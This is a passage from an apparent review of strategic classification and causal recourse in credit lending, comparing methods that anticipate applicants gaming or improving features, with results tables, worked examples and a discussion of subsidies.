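In their model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person will spend up to 2 units of effort to be accepted. Suppose the classifier accepts anyone for whom w·x is at least 0. A person who can change only certain features can get accepted if w·x is at least −2√(vᵀSv), where v contains the weights of those features and S has larger entries for features that are easier to change. The formula predicts who would get accepted by gaming or improving, so training can take both into account. A larger λ leads to more improvement but also more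 errors, and if λ is very large, the classifier accepts everyone.

The experiments assumed that gaming was cheaper than improvement. These are the results on two credit datasets:

| Data | Training | Error before gaming | Error after gaming | Could be accepted by improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Ordinary | 29.5% | 34.7% | 43.7% |
| | Without gameable features | 29.7% | 29.7% | 40.8% |
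| | Chen and colleagues | 29.6% | 29.4% | 55.5% |
| German credit | Ordinary | 30.9% | 39.3% | 31.7% |
| | Without gameable features | 36.1% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 34.7% | 34.2% | 53.0% |

The last column gives the share of unqualified people whom the classifier would accept if they changed only improvable features. It doesn't show whether they would then repay, and "improvable" features can change in either direction. In one case from the credit card data, the easiest way for a rejected person to be accepted included lowering her education level from 3 to 2. Chen and colleagues then added a penalty for encouraging changes in a forbidden direction. With the penalty, she could be accepted by reducing her months overdue from 1 to 0, without changing her education level.

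If people can change each feature independently, requiring non-negative weights would have the same effect as this penalty. The two differ when raising one feature makes it harder to raise another. Suppose the weights are 1 on credit score and 0.2 on savings, and S has 1s on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. The easiest response is then to cut savings by one unit for every three units added to the credit score. Monotonicity would allow this rule because both weights are positive, but the direction penalty would discourage it.

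The method requires the lender to know which features affect repayment, but not to have a full causal model. In tests on synthetic data, Chen and colleagues deliberately put one feature in the wrong category. When they treated a gameable feature as improvable, their classifier's error after gaming was 25.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for a classifier that left out the features labelled gameable. When they treated an improvable feature as gameable, the error was 23.6 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for ordinary training.

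*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* includes a group fairness criterion, which Chen's method lacks, and helps explain why separate cut-offs can weaken the incentive to improve. Its simulations put credit scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaming adds between 0.07 and 0.45 to a score, while improvement adds at least 0.45 but costs 50% more. Someone with a score of 0.15 who faces a cut-off of 0.6 has to improve, because gaming won't raise her score enough. If the firm lowers her group's cut-off to 0.2, either option is certain to work, and she chooses gaming because it costs less.

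The paper proves that, under certain conditions, lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off reduces improvement in that group, even if the firm anticipates how people will respond. Such a firm doesn't have to lower the cut-off as far, because it counts people who will qualify by improving. But it needs to know what gaming and improvement cost and how much each raises scores. The paper's model assumes that no action lowers a score, so it can't show whether anticipating responses would prevent worsening.

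### Recommending only improvements

A lender can also restrict its advice. In their paper on *improvement-focused causal recourse*, König and colleagues look for the least costly action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after a, given what is known about the person) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome and γ is the chosen level of confidence. The method recommends only changes to causes of the outcome. In the Covid example, it might suggest vaccination but not cough drops.

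One version tailors the prediction to the individual and needs a full causal model, with an equation for each feature and for the outcome. The other predicts the average effect for people who share the characteristics that the action doesn't change. It needs only a diagram of what causes what, but assumes no unobserved common causes.

König and colleagues compared improvement-focused advice with two standard methods on four synthetic or partly synthetic datasets. On the three where gaming was possible, almost nobody who followed the standard advice achieved the good outcome, while those who followed the improvement-focused advice reliably did. For a programming job, the standard advice was to polish a GitHub profile, and the improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or more experience. People who followed the standard advice were also unlikely to be accepted by other models of similar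 accuracy trained on the same data. Those who followed the improvement-focused advice were much more likely to be accepted, but the advice took more effort to follow. These results assume that the causal knowledge is correct.

If the lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance of success exceeds t, someone who follows the advice will be accepted with probability at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this is 90 per cent. The guarantee holds only if predictions match the true chances on average, which they may not do in a classifier adjusted to equalise recourse. Restricting the advice can't make up for a rule that rewards worsening. Under the rule that subtracts savings from income, an applicant who is 5 short and follows the lender's advice to save 5 more ends up 10 short, even if the extra savings make her a safer borrower.

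### Retraining with a causal model

Avasarala and colleagues use causal knowledge to choose the model as well as the advice. They look for a *stable* model, meaning one that retraining would reproduce exactly after people have responded to it. People respond to a linear score with weights w by making the changes

(κ/2) C⁻¹Gw

where κ sets how strongly they respond, C measures how hard each feature is to change, and G describes how a change in one feature spreads to the others. A second set of causal effects determines how the true outcome changes. In the experiments, savings changed even when people couldn't alter them directly, because income affected them.

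The algorithm predicts these responses, retrains the model on the predicted data and repeats. The theory guarantees convergence only if responses are weak enough, with κ below about 0.00000001 for the two datasets tested. In practice, repeated retraining converged quickly on Taiwanese credit card data at every κ tried, but failed to converge on partly synthetic loan data when κ was 5, 10 or 15. A version that updates the model gradually made steadier progress. The stable models predicted outcomes better than a model that ignored people's responses, and this advantage grew as κ increased.

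These results provide little evidence about boundary inversion. The response formula doesn't include the person's own features, so everyone makes the same change and nobody overtakes anyone else, whereas the defaulters did in the earlier example of a reversal. The linear model also has no constant term. If it had one and were fitted by ordinary least squares, a uniform shift in everyone's features and outcomes would change the constant but not the weights.

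Another problem is that higher scores are supposed to be better, but the paper's printed formula for the loan data gives lower scores to people with more income and savings. For the credit card data, the outcome is the predicted probability of default, unless the researchers reversed the labels first. If the experiments used these definitions, the recommended changes would have made people worse borrowers. Avasarala and colleagues assume that the causal model is known and leave uncertainty about it to future work.

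### Changing applicants' circumstances

A government or charity could help the disadvantaged group reach the boundary instead of moving it. It could offer training programmes, as in the plans that Gumucio and Zhang's method produces for job seekers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider subsidies, using their example of two income groups whose rejected members fall an average of 0.80 and 1.60 below a cut-off of 0.

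In one version, everyone in the second group whose income is below −1.5 receives a payment of 1.5. Nobody crosses the cut-off, so the lender's decisions stay the same. The second group's average shortfall drops to about 0.92, which reduces the recourse gap from 0.80 to 0.12, and the subsidy costs 0.34 per member of the group. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that subsidies like this equalise the required effort, but a single flat payment can't fully do that without pushing some people over the cut-off. Paying each rejected member of the second group half their shortfall would close the gap completely and cost 0.40 per member.

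The subsidy moves the cost of equal recourse from the lender to whoever funds the subsidy. In this example, the funder needs to know only the income distributions. With several linked features, the funder would need a causal model to predict how a payment would affect a person's other features.

The funder's eligibility rule also matters. In the model, eligibility depends on a background factor that people can't change. If it depended on reported income instead, the flat payment would itself reward people for lowering their income. Someone with an income of −1.4 would receive nothing and have to earn 1.4 more to get the loan, but if she let her income fall to just below −1.5, the payment would bring her almost to the cut-off. Paying half the shortfall avoids this, because anyone who earns more still ends up closer to acceptance.
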